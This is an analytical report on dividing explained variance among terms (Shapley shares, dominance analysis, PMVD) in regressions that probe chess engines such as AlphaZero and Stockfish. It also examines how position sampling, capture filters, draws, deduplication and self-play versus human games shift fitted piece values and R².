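*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) shows the two terms as overlapping circles, where each term's Shapley share is its unique share plus half the overlap.

| Share | Material | Mobility | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
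| Alone | 0.490 | 0.360 | 0.850 | How well does the term predict the value output by itself? |
| Unique | 0.134 | 0.004 | 0.139 | How much does the regression lose without the term? |
| Sequential, material first | 0.490 | 0.004 | 0.494 | How much does mobility add to material? |
| Sequential, mobility first | 0.134 | 0.360 | 0.494 | How much does material add to mobility? |
| Shapley | 0.312 | 0.182 | 0.494 | How much does the term add on average over both orders? |

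Mobility's share is anywhere from 0.004 to 0.36, so a statement that mobility "explains 18%" of the evaluation means little without the rule.

Overlapping circles can't represent every case, because the overlap can be negative. If mobility correlated at only 0.3 with the value output, it would explain a share of 0.09 alone but add 0.188 to the share explained by material. Mobility would then be more useful for correcting a prediction based on material than for predicting the output alone.

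### The Shapley rule

Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here the members are the p terms, and the winnings of any set S of terms are R²(S), the explained share of a regression on that set. The share of term j is

φⱼ = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [R²(S ∪ {j}) − R²(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other terms, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of terms in S. The square bracket is what term j adds to S. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the terms in S come before j. With three terms it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single terms and 1/3 for the pair.

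Statisticians often call the result LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it for regression in 1980. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) traces several rediscoveries under other names, such as "averaging over orderings" and "hierarchical partitioning", so papers that seem to use different methods may report the same quantity.

The main argument for the rule is that it is the only one with certain properties. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list four:

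- The shares add up to the total.
- Two terms that add the same amount to every set of other terms get equal shares.
- A term that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- If the quantity to divide is the sum of two others, each term's share is the sum of its shares of those two.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*, derive the same rule from fewer properties. They keep the first two and add a requirement that a term's share can fall from one sample to another only if at least one of its contributions falls. With least squares, no share is negative, because adding a term never lowers R².

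None of these properties determines which terms a researcher should list. If a researcher enters mobility twice, the predictions and the total of 0.494 don't change, but material's Shapley share drops from 0.312 to 0.253, and the two copies of mobility together get 0.241 instead of 0.182. Near-copies have almost the same effect. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to treat related terms as a single term when dividing the total. Grouping the two copies brings mobility's share back to 0.182.

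The rule requires a regression for every possible set of terms, which means 2ᵖ regressions for p terms. That is 64 for the six terms in the AlphaZero study, 8,192 for Stockfish's thirteen, and over a million for twenty. Each R² can be computed from just the correlations among the terms and the value output, so a computer can run 8,192 regressions quickly. For longer lists, researchers can draw random orders, add the terms one by one and average each term's gain in R². The gains in any one order add up to the full R², so if every term's average uses the same orders, sampling affects only how the total is divided.

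### Dominance analysis and relative weights

Dominance analysis compares terms in pairs. One term completely dominates another if it adds more to every set of the remaining terms. In the two-term example there are no remaining terms, so material dominates mobility because 0.49 is more than 0.36. With thirteen terms there are 2,048 such comparisons for each pair, and a term that adds more in all of them also has the larger Shapley share. When neither term does, researchers can use an average called general dominance, which Chang and Chen note is identical to the Shapley share.

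Relative weights are a shortcut that J. W. Johnson published in 2000. The method starts from the uncorrelated variables closest to the original terms, which in this example have weights of 0.60 and 0.37. Their squares, 0.356 and 0.139, divide the 0.494 between the new variables. The method then passes these amounts back to the original terms in proportion to squared correlations. The new "material" variable has a squared correlation of 0.8 with material and 0.2 with mobility, and the new "mobility" variable has the reverse:

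material: 0.8 × 0.356 + 0.2 × 0.139 = 0.312

mobility: 0.2 × 0.356 + 0.8 × 0.139 = 0.182.

These relative weights match the Shapley shares exactly, as they always do with two terms. With three or more terms, the two methods generally give different results. Some statisticians argued in 2014 that the derivation of relative weights is flawed and that researchers should stop using them. Chang and Chen defend them as one of several workable approximations to general dominance. This dispute hardly matters for the term lists in the chess studies, because the exact Shapley shares take little computation.

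### Credit for a term with no weight

The main objection to the Shapley rule is that a term can get credit just because it correlates with another. Suppose material correlates with the value output at 0.7 and with mobility at 0.8, and mobility's correlation with the output is 0.56, exactly what its overlap with material produces (0.8 × 0.7). Mobility's fitted weight and unique share are then both zero, but its Shapley share is 0.56² / 2 = 0.157, about a third of the total of 0.49. Owen and Prieur show more generally that if an output equals one variable, a second variable that correlates with it at ρ gets a share of ρ²/2.

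Owen and Prieur nevertheless defend the rule with an extreme case. If two variables determine each other exactly, the output can be written as a function of either one alone, so equal credit is reasonable however different their coefficients are. This is a good argument if the goal is to find what information predicts the output. In the zero-weight example, someone who knew only the mobility score could still explain 31% of the variance.

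Coleman also replies that a variable with no weight of its own may still matter because it affects another variable in the regression. Within a single chess position, extra pieces create mobility, but not the reverse. This causal argument therefore supports the sequential shares with material first, 0.490 and 0.004, better than it supports splitting the overlap equally.

The proportional rule, known as PMVD, gives a term with no weight a share of zero. It also averages over orders, but it gives more weight to orders that leave little for the later terms to explain. In the original example, putting material first leaves 0.0044 for mobility, and putting mobility first leaves 0.1344 for material. Weighting the orders by the inverse of these amounts gives them 96.8% and 3.2% of the total weight:

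material: 0.968 × 0.490 + 0.032 × 0.134 = 0.479

mobility: 0.968 × 0.0044 + 0.032 × 0.360 = 0.016.

As mobility's fitted coefficient approaches zero, so does the amount left for it to explain after material. The order with material first then gets all the weight, and mobility's share disappears. With more terms, the rule weights each order by the inverse of the product of the amounts left after each step.

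Another approach keeps the fitted weights fixed instead of refitting the regression for every set of terms. Owen and Prieur show that if the value of a set is the variance of the sum of its terms, a term's Shapley value is its covariance with the total. For standardised variables, this equals the term's fitted weight times its correlation with the value output. The table compares the rules for mobility at three levels of that correlation.

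| Mobility's correlation with the value output | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 0.11 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Unique share | 0.004 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Shapley share | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.130 |
| PMVD | 0.016 | 0 | 0.019 |
| Weight × correlation | 0.067 | 0 | −0.083 |

The Shapley share falls steadily as mobility's weight passes through zero and turns negative, so it doesn't show that the sign has changed. The product of weight and correlation does change sign, but a negative share of explained variance is hard to interpret. PMVD gives no share to a term with zero weight and never produces negative shares. However, it depends on small remainders of explained variance, and Coleman reports that its confidence intervals are wide when terms correlate. He also notes that PMVD software is patented in the United States.

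Readers could see how much of each term's credit comes from overlap if studies published its Shapley share alongside the share it explains alone and its unique share.

### Replacing R-squared under a tanh or logistic link

A regression with a link function can use the same averaging, but it needs a suitable measure of fit. Acemoglu and colleagues ask for a measure that never falls when a term is added, is 0 for a constant prediction and is 1 for a perfect one. For generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, they recommend the Kullback-Leibler R², or the share of deviance explained. Deviance takes the place of squared error. For an expected score y and a prediction μ, both between 0 and 1, it is

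d(y, μ) = 2 [y ln(y/μ) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − μ))],

and the measure is

R²_KL = 1 − Σ d(y, μ̂) / Σ d(y, ȳ),

where μ̂ is the regression's prediction and ȳ is the mean expected score. In an ordinary linear regression the same definition gives the usual R².

A tanh link needs no separate treatment. Since (1 + tanh S)/2 = 1/(1 + exp(−2S)), a tanh fit to win probability minus loss probability is equivalent to a logistic fit to expected score with weights twice as large.

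Software for logistic regression often reports McFadden's index instead, which compares log-likelihoods without subtracting the best achievable value. It equals the Kullback-Leibler R² when every outcome is 0 or 1, but a network's expected scores lie in between. For four positions with expected scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a perfect prediction has a Kullback-Leibler R² of 1 but a McFadden index of only 0.15. The McFadden index for a chess network can therefore be low even when the concepts predict its expected scores very well.

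Deviance also weights errors differently from squared error. Predicting 0.90 when the expected score is 0.99 adds about four times as much deviance as predicting 0.41 when it is 0.50, although both predictions are off by 0.09. So Shapley shares of deviance and of variance are not interchangeable.

Shares are guaranteed not to be negative only if the regression optimises the measure that the researcher divides. McGrath and colleagues minimised absolute error, so adding a term to their regression could lower R² and produce a negative share. They could divide the reduction in absolute error instead. With a tanh fit that minimises squared error, the researcher can still divide the ordinary R².

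Acemoglu and colleagues also distinguish a term's share of the explained deviance from its share of the total. In their model of car insurance claim counts, the type of car accounts for 30% of the explained deviance but only 1% of the total for drivers with at least one claim. A chess concept could likewise be the most important term in a regression that explains very little.

### The Shapley shares for Stockfish 14.1

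Among the studies discussed here, only *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* reports Shapley shares of this kind for a chess network. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated them from sampled orderings of the terms, for both the neural network and the hand-written evaluation. The terms named after pieces score how well those pieces are placed, for example whether rooks are on open files. The last column, calculated for this report, divides each of the neural network's shares by their total.

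| Term | Neural | Hand-written | Neural, % of its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 55.0 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 25.0 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7.3 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 5.3 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 3.1 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 2.5 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.5 |
| Rooks | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.4 |
| Bishops | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.3 |
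| Pawns | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Knights | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Queens | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.0 |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 | 100 |

Material makes up about the same proportion of what the thirteen terms explain for the network (55%) as for the hand-written evaluation (57%). Its share of the total output is lower for the network, at 0.412 against 0.573, but so are most of the other terms' shares, because the thirteen terms explain less of the network's output. These figures therefore give little support to the researchers' conclusion that the network puts less weight on material. As a proportion of what the terms explain, king safety does fall from 8.6% in the hand-written evaluation to 2.5% in the network, while passed pawns rise from 4.5% to 7.3% and winnable from 14.7% to 25.0%.

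The increase in winnable's share is odd, because its fitted weight in the network was below the hand-written value of 1. But a term's share need not follow its weight when the term partly cancels others, as winnable does. Suppose material has a standard deviation of 1 and winnable 0.6, and they correlate at −0.6. Winnable's Shapley share is 0.18 if the evaluation is exactly the sum of the two, and also 0.18 if the evaluation is material alone. The share comes from winnable's correction of material in the first case, and only from its correlation with material in the second. The table therefore can't show that Stockfish's network relies more on whether an endgame is winnable.

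The shares in the table's hand-written column add up to 1.000, as they must. Those in the neural column add up to 0.749, but the same study puts the explained share for the network at less than 50%. Material and winnable alone add up to 0.599, and the other terms can't lower that total because least-squares Shapley shares can't be negative. The table and the figure of under 50% therefore can't describe the same least-squares regression on the same positions.

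Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap of about 0.25. Fryer and colleagues quote a formula for the sampling variance of R², 4κR²(1 − R²)²/n, where κ is 1 for normally distributed data and larger for data with more extreme values. With 100,000 positions and an R² of 0.5, the standard error is 0.002 for normal data and 0.022 if κ is 100. Too few sampled orders wouldn't explain the gap either if every term's average used the same orders. The exact total in the hand-written column suggests that this part of the calculation worked.

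Confusing a correlation with its square wouldn't explain the figure, because 0.749 squared is 0.56, still more than half. The score for a regression with no terms may instead have been nonzero. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the shares then add up to the full score minus that starting score, so a starting score of −0.25 would turn a total of 0.5 into 0.75. But the hand-written column would probably have shown a similar error, and it doesn't.

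Two other explanations fit both columns. Pálsson and Björnsson may have used different positions for the two results, for instance by leaving out extreme evaluations in one. The hand-written column would still add up to 1, because its terms reproduce that evaluation on any set of positions. Alternatively, the figure under 50% may come from a fit that minimised absolute error, which they also tried. That would lower R² for the network but not for the hand-written evaluation. However, the drop would have to be very large, and the two losses gave similar piece values, so different positions seem more likely. A reporting error is also possible.

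Someone could settle the question by using Pálsson's public code to run the full regression and the Shapley calculation on the same 100,000 positions and print both totals. Until then, the explained share for this network could be just under a half or about three quarters. The percentages in the last column are more reliable than the raw shares if the totals differ because of a common scaling error, but not if the two totals come from different positions.

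### Dividing one evaluation among the pieces

Spinnato applies the same Shapley formula to the evaluation of a single position, using a technique called SHAP. The members of the team are the pieces other than the kings, and the value of a set of pieces is Stockfish's expected score for White when only those pieces and the kings are on the board. With only the kings left, the game is drawn and the expected score is 0.5, so the contributions of all the pieces add up to the position's expected score minus 0.5.

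In an invented example, White has a rook and a pawn and Black has only a king. White's expected score is 1.0 with both, 1.0 with only the rook, 0.7 with only the pawn and 0.5 with neither.

rook: [(1.0 − 0.5) + (1.0 − 0.7)] / 2 = 0.4

pawn: [(0.7 − 0.5) + (1.0 − 1.0)] / 2 = 0.1

The pawn gets 0.1 although removing it from the actual position would change nothing, a problem Spinnato warns about. A contribution is an average over many altered boards, many of which could never arise from the position under study.

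The method can still detect differences that a piece count misses. In one of his positions, a white rook with open lines contributes 0.56 to White's side, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's. In another, a white pawn helps Black because it blocks White from delivering checkmate on several of the altered boards.

Some altered boards are illegal, for example because the side to move is giving checkmate. The program then switches the side to move and scores the position as a draw if it is still illegal. Kings never get a contribution because the engine can't evaluate a board without them. The number of altered boards doubles with each added piece, and Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, a calculation that takes around five minutes. For boards with more pieces, a cap of 10,000 altered boards covers only a tiny fraction of those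 possible.

These contributions can be negative, and they don't measure explained variance. If a piece added 0.1 to White's expected score in every position of a sample, it would get credit in each but explain none of the variation between them. If a concept added 0.1 in half the positions and subtracted 0.1 in the other half, its average contribution would be zero, but it would account for a variance of 0.01. Averaging piece contributions over many games therefore doesn't produce the Shapley shares of a regression, even though both calculations use the same formula.

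## How the mix of positions changes the fit

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* gives two figures for the total share of variance explained for Stockfish 14.1, just under a half and about three quarters. Both could be right if they come from different positions, because the variance to be explained depends on which positions the researcher collects. The explained share therefore depends on both the network and the sample.

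### The spread of a term

Suppose a network's value output is a + bx + e, where x is a single term and e is everything else, unrelated to x and with variance s². The term contributes b²Var(x) to the variance of the output, so

R² = b²Var(x) / (b²Var(x) + s²).

If b and s² both equal 1, R² is 0.8 when x has a variance of 4 in the sample and 0.5 when x has a variance of 1. The network responds to the term in the same way in both samples, and the typical error is 1 in both. The blog post *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012) uses this formula to show that R² can be anywhere between 0 and 1 depending only on how widely x varies.

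Publishing the typical error alongside R² helps, but the error also depends on the sample, because some positions are harder to predict than others. Tang and colleagues trained the same network design on two collections of games and got average errors of 65 and 73 centipawns.

### From 10% lopsided positions to 1%

In the earlier example, material was level in 90% of positions, one side was 900 centipawns ahead in the other 10%, and a positional term added or subtracted 50 centipawns in every position. Now suppose one side is 900 centipawns ahead in only 1% of positions.

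| | 10% lopsided | 1% lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from material (centipawns squared) | 81,000 | 8,100 |
| Variance from the positional term | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Positional share, in centipawns | 3.0% | 23.6% |
| Positional share, win-minus-loss scale (Lichess curve) | 8.1% | 49% |
| Typical error when predicting from material alone | 50 centipawns | 50 centipawns |

All four shares describe the same network. One researcher could report that positional factors explain 3% of its evaluation and another that they explain half, without either making a mistake. If both have saved their data, they can reweight one sample to match the other. Counting each lopsided position in the 10% sample as 1/11 of a position reproduces the results for the 1% sample.

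Level positions are common in real games. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, used Stockfish to evaluate about 9,500 positions from 100 games of the 2023 World Rapid Championship. About 64% were within 100 centipawns of equality. The mean evaluation was 23 centipawns in White's favour, and the median was 19.

The 64% of positions evaluated within 100 centipawns of zero have little influence on R² in centipawns. Each adds at most 100² = 10,000 to the sum of squares about zero, while a position at 400 centipawns adds 160,000. If the other 36% were all at 400, the near-level positions would contribute at most a tenth of the total. R² would then depend mostly on how well the concepts predict large advantages.

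### Correlations and weights that change with the sample

The choice of positions also affects how strongly the terms correlate. Suppose a network's evaluation is the sum of material and mobility, each with a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, plus a residual with a variance of 1. If the terms correlate at 0.8, together they explain 78% of the variance, and dropping mobility lowers that by 8 percentage points. In a sample with more gambits, the terms might not correlate at all. They would then explain 67%, and dropping mobility would lower that by 33 points, even though the true weights and the spread of each term are the same in both samples.

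The best-fitting weights stay the same when the mix of positions changes only if the true relation is a straight line. If it curves, the best line depends on where the data lie, as *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains. On the Lichess curve, a line fitted to V has a slope of 0.182 per 100 centipawns for material leads of 100 centipawns, and 0.103 for leads of 900.

Two studies could therefore publish quite different weights for the same network without contradicting each other. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) makes this point about regressions in general. A narrow range of data also makes a linear model look more accurate than it is. The Lichess curve is almost straight between −100 and +100 centipawns, so a good linear fit there is no evidence that the relationship stays linear for larger advantages.

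A term whose effect depends on the phase of the game causes the same problem. Suppose a term determines the evaluation completely, with a weight of 1 in middlegames and 2 in endgames, and varies equally in both. A sample with equal numbers of each gives a fitted weight of 1.5 and an R² of 0.90. If 90% of the positions are middlegames, the fitted weight is 1.1 and R² is 0.93. Fitting the phases separately would give R² = 1 in each.

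Selecting positions by their evaluation can distort the weights even if the relation between concepts and evaluation is linear. Suppose a network's evaluation is exactly material plus activity, and a researcher keeps only positions with an evaluation of 0. In those positions, an equal deficit in activity offsets any material advantage, so a regression on material alone gives material a weight of zero. Press and Golubev's two bands of Stockfish evaluations are a milder case of selecting on the quantity to be predicted.

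### Unequal piece counts and unfinished exchanges

To estimate AlphaZero's piece values, McGrath and colleagues kept only positions with unequal piece counts. This is sensible for estimating weights, but it would inflate the share of variance explained. In the 900/50 example, keeping only the lopsided positions raises material's share of the centipawn variance to 99.7%, whether they made up 10% or 1% of the original sample. The researchers used this filter only for the piece-value fit, so an R² for the piece counts and an R² for the six Stockfish terms would be computed on different sets of positions.

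Other filters remove unfinished exchanges, in which a player's material lead is about to disappear. *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Pav, 2025) tested how much these positions matter. Pav took one random position from each of about four million human games on Lichess, then used logistic regression to predict the result from the piece-count differences, the players' ratings and whose turn it was. The weights are in rating points, so an extra knight with a weight of 147 improves a player's odds as much as a 147-point rating lead.

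| Piece | All positions | No capture on the next half-move | No capture on the next two half-moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 60 | 68 | 70 |
| Knight | 147 | 195 | 199 |
| Bishop | 168 | 214 | 219 |
| Rook | 248 | 311 | 316 |
| Queen | 479 | 650 | 656 |

Removing positions where the next half-move was a capture raised the pawn's weight by 12% and the other weights by 25% to 36%. The queen's value therefore rose from 8.0 pawns to 9.6. The stricter filter removed another half million positions and changed little.

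Pav warns that filtering out captures can also hide part of what material is worth, since capturing pieces is one way to win. The filter removes both positions where a recapture is about to restore the material balance and positions where a player is about to take an undefended rook.

The blog post *Finding the value of pieces* instead removes positions where the last move was a capture or promotion. The two filters treat an ordinary exchange of knights differently.

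| Position | Material | Filter on the next half-move | Filter on the last half-move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | Level | Removes it | Keeps it |
| After the first capture | One side a knight ahead | Removes it | Removes it |
| After the recapture | Level | Keeps it | Removes it |

Both filters remove the misleading position in the middle of an exchange. They can still miss one if the opponent gives check before recapturing, because the position after the check comes neither just after a capture nor just before one. With the backward-looking filter, 100,000 positions from engine games gave values of 3.16 pawns for a knight, 3.28 for a bishop, 4.93 for a rook and 9.82 for a queen.

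McGrath and colleagues describe no capture filter. Their absolute-error loss limits the influence of unfinished exchanges but leaves them in the sample.

### Draws, openings and duplicates

Leaving out drawn games can change piece values even more. Rasmus Bååth did so in the blog post *Big Data and Chess* (2015), because his logistic regression needed every game to be a win or a loss. He estimated that a queen was worth only about four pawns.

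An invented example shows how dropping draws could contribute to this. Suppose players who are a pawn up win 40% of games, draw 55% and lose 5%, while players who are a queen up win 95%, draw 4% and lose 1%. If draws count as half a win, an extra queen changes the log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up the effects of the pieces, by 4.8 times as much as an extra pawn. Without draws the ratio is only 2.2, because the player with the extra pawn wins eight of every nine decisive games. A regression on a network's output does not require dropping draws, but a database of decisive games would still contain fewer level positions.

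An opening cut-off drops the first several moves of each game, so it mostly removes positions with level material. Suppose 30% of the positions in the sample with 1% lopsided positions come from the opening, and all of these are level. Removing them raises the proportion of lopsided positions to 1.4% and lowers the positional share in centipawns from 23.6% to 17.8%.

A cut-off may also remove some unusual sacrifices. *Big Data and Chess Follow-up* (Bååth, 2015) found that piece counts in the first ten moves hardly predict the result, and that losing a rook was even associated with a slightly higher chance of winning. Bååth suspects that a couple of games with rook sacrifices caused this.

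Removing duplicates also reduces the share of opening positions, because they repeat most often. If 100,000 games have 80 positions each, the starting position makes up one in 80 of the raw positions, but counts only once after deduplication. The raw set includes each position as often as it occurs in the games, which suits a question about typical play. The deduplicated set gives more weight to rare positions.

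McGrath and colleagues identified duplicates by their FEN strings, a standard text code for chess positions. A full FEN string includes move counters, so the same board reached a move later counts as a new position unless the researcher strips the counters. AlphaZero's network also takes the seven preceding positions as input, so it can give different values to two copies of the same board, and deduplication keeps only one copy.

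Limiting the number of positions taken from each game changes the balance between short and long games. If every position is included, a 90-move game supplies three times as many as a 30-move game, including more endgame positions. Taking one position per game, as Pav did, gives both games equal weight.

### Game phase

Pav also fitted piece values separately for different stages of the game, with extra terms for passed pawns. The pawn column below gives the value of an ordinary pawn, and the last column gives the bonus for a passed pawn one step from promotion.

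| Half-moves played | Pawn | Knight | Rook | Queen | Passed-pawn bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 23 | 97 | 174 | 379 | 9 |
| 50–59 | 69 | 217 | 339 | 700 | 93 |
| 90–99 | 92 | 262 | 429 | 778 | 181 |

Every weight rises, but the pawn's rises faster than the other pieces', so a queen's value falls from 16.6 ordinary pawns to 8.5. Pálsson and Björnsson found the same narrowing in Stockfish's evaluations. Part of the rise in the raw weights in Pav's data may come from how the positions were selected. Games that last 90 half-moves are not typical, and Pav suspects that late positions are less often in the middle of an exchange.

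Other results fit this pattern less well. In the engine games of *Comments on piece values*, the queen's value fell from 9.76 pawns with more than 16 pieces on the board to 9.29 with 16 or fewer, but the rook's rose from 4.01 to 4.65. In the human games Bååth analysed, the values of the pieces relative to the pawn rose as the game went on and nearly reached the textbook values by moves 50 to 60. He doesn't describe a capture filter, so unfinished exchanges may have lowered his early values.

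A pooled value can also fall outside the range of the values for the separate phases. The same blogger's earlier fit to all phases valued the rook at 4.93 pawns, more than either 4.01 or 4.65. The later fits used new games, which may account for some of the difference. Pooling can also raise the rook's value above both if rook imbalances occur mostly in endgames, where all weights are high, and pawn imbalances mostly in middlegames, where all weights are lower.

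Like all these fits, AlphaZero's value output predicts game results, so its piece weights probably vary with the phase of the game too, though not necessarily by the same amounts.

Pálsson and Björnsson trained separate probes on Stockfish's network for eight ranges of piece count. With fewer pieces on the board, the probes fit the winnable and passed-pawn terms better, which the researchers take to mean that these concepts become more relevant to the network. However, passed-pawn scores probably vary more in endgames, so a probe with errors of the same size would get a higher r² there.

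### Splitting the data by game

Consecutive positions in a game differ by only one move. An extra knight often stays on the board for many moves, and a regression that underrates a passed pawn in one position will probably underrate it in the next. For this reason, AlphaZero's developers limited its training to an average of at most 30 positions per game. If neighbouring positions are split between the training and test sets, a flexible model can do well on the test by memorizing training positions.

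Tang and colleagues ran into this problem with their piece-value networks. Each row of their data describes the removal of one piece, and each position has about 23 rows. They first split the rows at random, which put rows from nearly every position in both the training and the validation set. They then assigned whole games to one set or the other, but 6–8% of the validation positions still appeared in the training data because different games share openings.

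Leakage usually makes a model look too good, so splitting the positions by game should have raised the validation error. Instead, the error fell from about 125 centipawns by an average of one to two centipawns for the nine networks that received the whole board, while the training error rose for seven of them. The researchers conclude that splitting by game reduced memorisation, but the small fall in validation error may only reflect which games ended up in the validation set. The error of three simpler networks also changed by up to about one centipawn, even though they received only a piece's type, colour and square and so couldn't recognise whole positions.

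The table labels these results as coming from a small collection of Magnus Carlsen's games, but the results for both splits probably come from grandmaster games from 2023. The row-split figures match those the researchers report elsewhere for the 2023 games. The simple networks also had errors of about 132 centipawns under both splits, compared with about 85 in another table for the Carlsen games.

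McGrath and colleagues' data could leak in the same way, because they drew their training and test sets from the same pool of positions, with about one training position per game. If the games were equally long, about 63% of the test positions would share a game with a training position. With 80 positions per game, only about 5% would be within two half-moves of a training position. This overlap is harmless for a fit with six terms, which can't memorise positions, but the probes could use thousands of activations, so the overlap was more likely to affect their results.

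### Error bars by game

Dependence within games makes ordinary error bars too narrow even when the model can't memorise anything. If each game supplies m positions, the sampling variance of a fitted weight is larger than for independent positions by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρₓρₑ,

where ρₓ is the correlation between a term's scores in two positions from the same game, and ρₑ is the same correlation for the residuals. Suppose both are 0.6. With ten positions per game, as in *Big Data and Chess* on average, the factor is 4.2, so 100,000 positions are worth about 24,000 independent ones. With 80 per game, they are worth about 3,400.

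A researcher can avoid estimating these correlations by using a bootstrap that resamples whole games. Each round draws as many games as the original sample had, with replacement, keeps all the sampled positions from every game drawn, and refits the regression. The spread of the weights over many rounds gives the error bars. Resampling individual positions would again wrongly treat neighbouring positions as independent.

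Pav used only one position per game, so resampling positions also resampled games. After 100 rounds, the 95% interval for the queen's weight was 645 to 653 rating points. The capture filter had moved that weight from 479 to 650, a change about twenty times the width of the interval. Pav concluded that such intervals were somewhat misleading and left them out of the later results.

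## Self-play positions and human-game positions compared

McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero, which had learned only from self-play, on positions from human games. Pálsson and Björnsson tested Stockfish's network on positions from engine games. The networks also differ, so comparing the two results can't show how much the source of the positions matters.

### How self-play produces its positions

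An engine that always played its preferred move would repeat the same game, so self-play systems add variety. AlphaZero chose the first 30 half-moves of each training game partly at random, favouring moves its search had examined more, and added noise to the network's move probabilities. It ended 80% of the games once a player's expected score fell to 5% or less, and played out the other 20%. Positions after that point, where V is outside ±0.9, therefore appear about a fifth as often as they would if every game were played out.

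Other systems produce a different mix of positions. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small AlphaZero-style network trained on 3.25 million games. About half began after a short random opening, and the rest began from archived positions that still had alternatives worth exploring. Training also favoured positions where the search had changed the network's move probabilities a lot. A random sample of positions from the network's games would therefore differ from the positions it trained on.

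Self-play can also miss positions that the network misjudges. In an example from *Search-contempt* (2025), a network scores a position at 0.004, almost level, although it is objectively lost, at −0.82. Human players might well reach this position, but the usual search leads self-play games elsewhere, so the network gets no result to learn from.

### Differences in the games

*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero's median game against itself, at one minute per move, lasted 68 moves. The median in Pav's sample of human games was 63 half-moves, or about 32 moves, after he dropped games shorter than 10 or longer than 150 half-moves. One reason for the difference is that AlphaZero's training didn't reward quick wins (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*). Self-play games that run to the end therefore contain more late positions, and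 probably more positions where the result is already clear.

Draws are much more common in engine games than in human games. McGrath and colleagues played AlphaZero's checkpoints at 64,000 and 128,000 training steps against each other, and 58% of the games from quiet openings and 34% of those from sharp openings were drawn. Two equally strong versions would probably draw more often. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examined human games on Lichess that had passed through opening positions Stockfish considers level. The draw rate was 3.8% for players rated below 1500, 4.2% for those between 1500 and 1800, and 5.5% for those above 1800.

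Positions from human games are also more often in the middle of an exchange. In about 25% of Pav's positions, the next half-move was a capture. A chess game can have at most 30 captures, which is 22% of the half-moves in an AlphaZero game of median length.

No one appears to have published comparable counts of material imbalances or unpunished blunders for self-play and human games. Humans probably leave more blunders unpunished, because self-play uses a search that finds many simple tactics. The network in *Otter* (2026), which predicts human moves, hardly got better at predicting results from single positions when trained on 117 million games. The paper attributes this to blunders and time pressure, but doesn't report how often a blunder goes unpunished.

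### The case for each source

McGrath and colleagues used human games partly to keep the positions fixed while the network changed. Suppose an extra pawn adds 0.15 to the weighted sum at both an early and a later checkpoint. The early checkpoint often loses pieces for nothing, so material has a standard deviation of 4 pawns in its games, compared with 1 pawn in the later checkpoint's games. Testing each checkpoint on its own games would make material's standardised weight fall from 0.60 to 0.15, even though the value of an extra pawn has not changed.

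This argument supports using a fixed set of positions, but that set could equally come from the final network's self-play. A better reason to use human games is their variety. Tomašev and colleagues caution that their AlphaZero games don't fully capture the diversity of human play. A regression can estimate the value of an unusual imbalance, such as a queen against three minor pieces, only if that imbalance occurs often enough in the sample.

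The argument for using self-play positions is that the network was trained to evaluate them. Its value output approximates the average game result only for positions like those in training, and only when the same players continue the game. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) makes a related point about Leela, whose value output is trained on games in which both sides search. The same network playing without search would reach different positions.

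The choice between self-play and human-game positions matters most for early checkpoints. AlphaZero began with random games, so after 2,000 training steps its network had learned from very weak play. A low weight for mobility on human positions at that stage could mean that the network's evaluation didn't yet depend on mobility, or that it did so only in the chaotic positions of its own games. Fitting the same checkpoint's evaluations on both kinds of position would help separate these explanations.

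Human games are the natural choice for explaining how a network evaluates positions people reach, and self-play games for describing how it evaluates positions in ordinary use.

### Piece values from three sources

Three sets of piece values come from game results, so they measure what an extra piece is worth to the players in those games, not how a network evaluates it. Tang and colleagues describe the AlphaZero values as based on predicted outcomes, but Tomašev and colleagues fitted them to the actual results. The Lichess blogger ubdip fitted the engine values to games by Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that also plays chess variants.

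| | AlphaZero self-play | Fairy-Stockfish games | Human games on Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Tomašev and colleagues | *Finding the value of pieces* | Pav |
| Positions | 10,000 | 100,000 | 3.0 million |
| Target | Game result | Game result | Game result |
| Link function | tanh, with squared error | Logistic | Logistic |
| Filter | None described | Last move not a capture or promotion | Next half-move not a capture |
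| Adjustment for player strength | None | None | Ratings, corrected for noise |
| Knight | 3.05 | 3.16 | 2.9 |
| Bishop | 3.33 | 3.28 | 3.2 |
| Rook | 5.63 | 4.93 | 4.6 |
| Queen | 9.5 | 9.82 | 9.6 |

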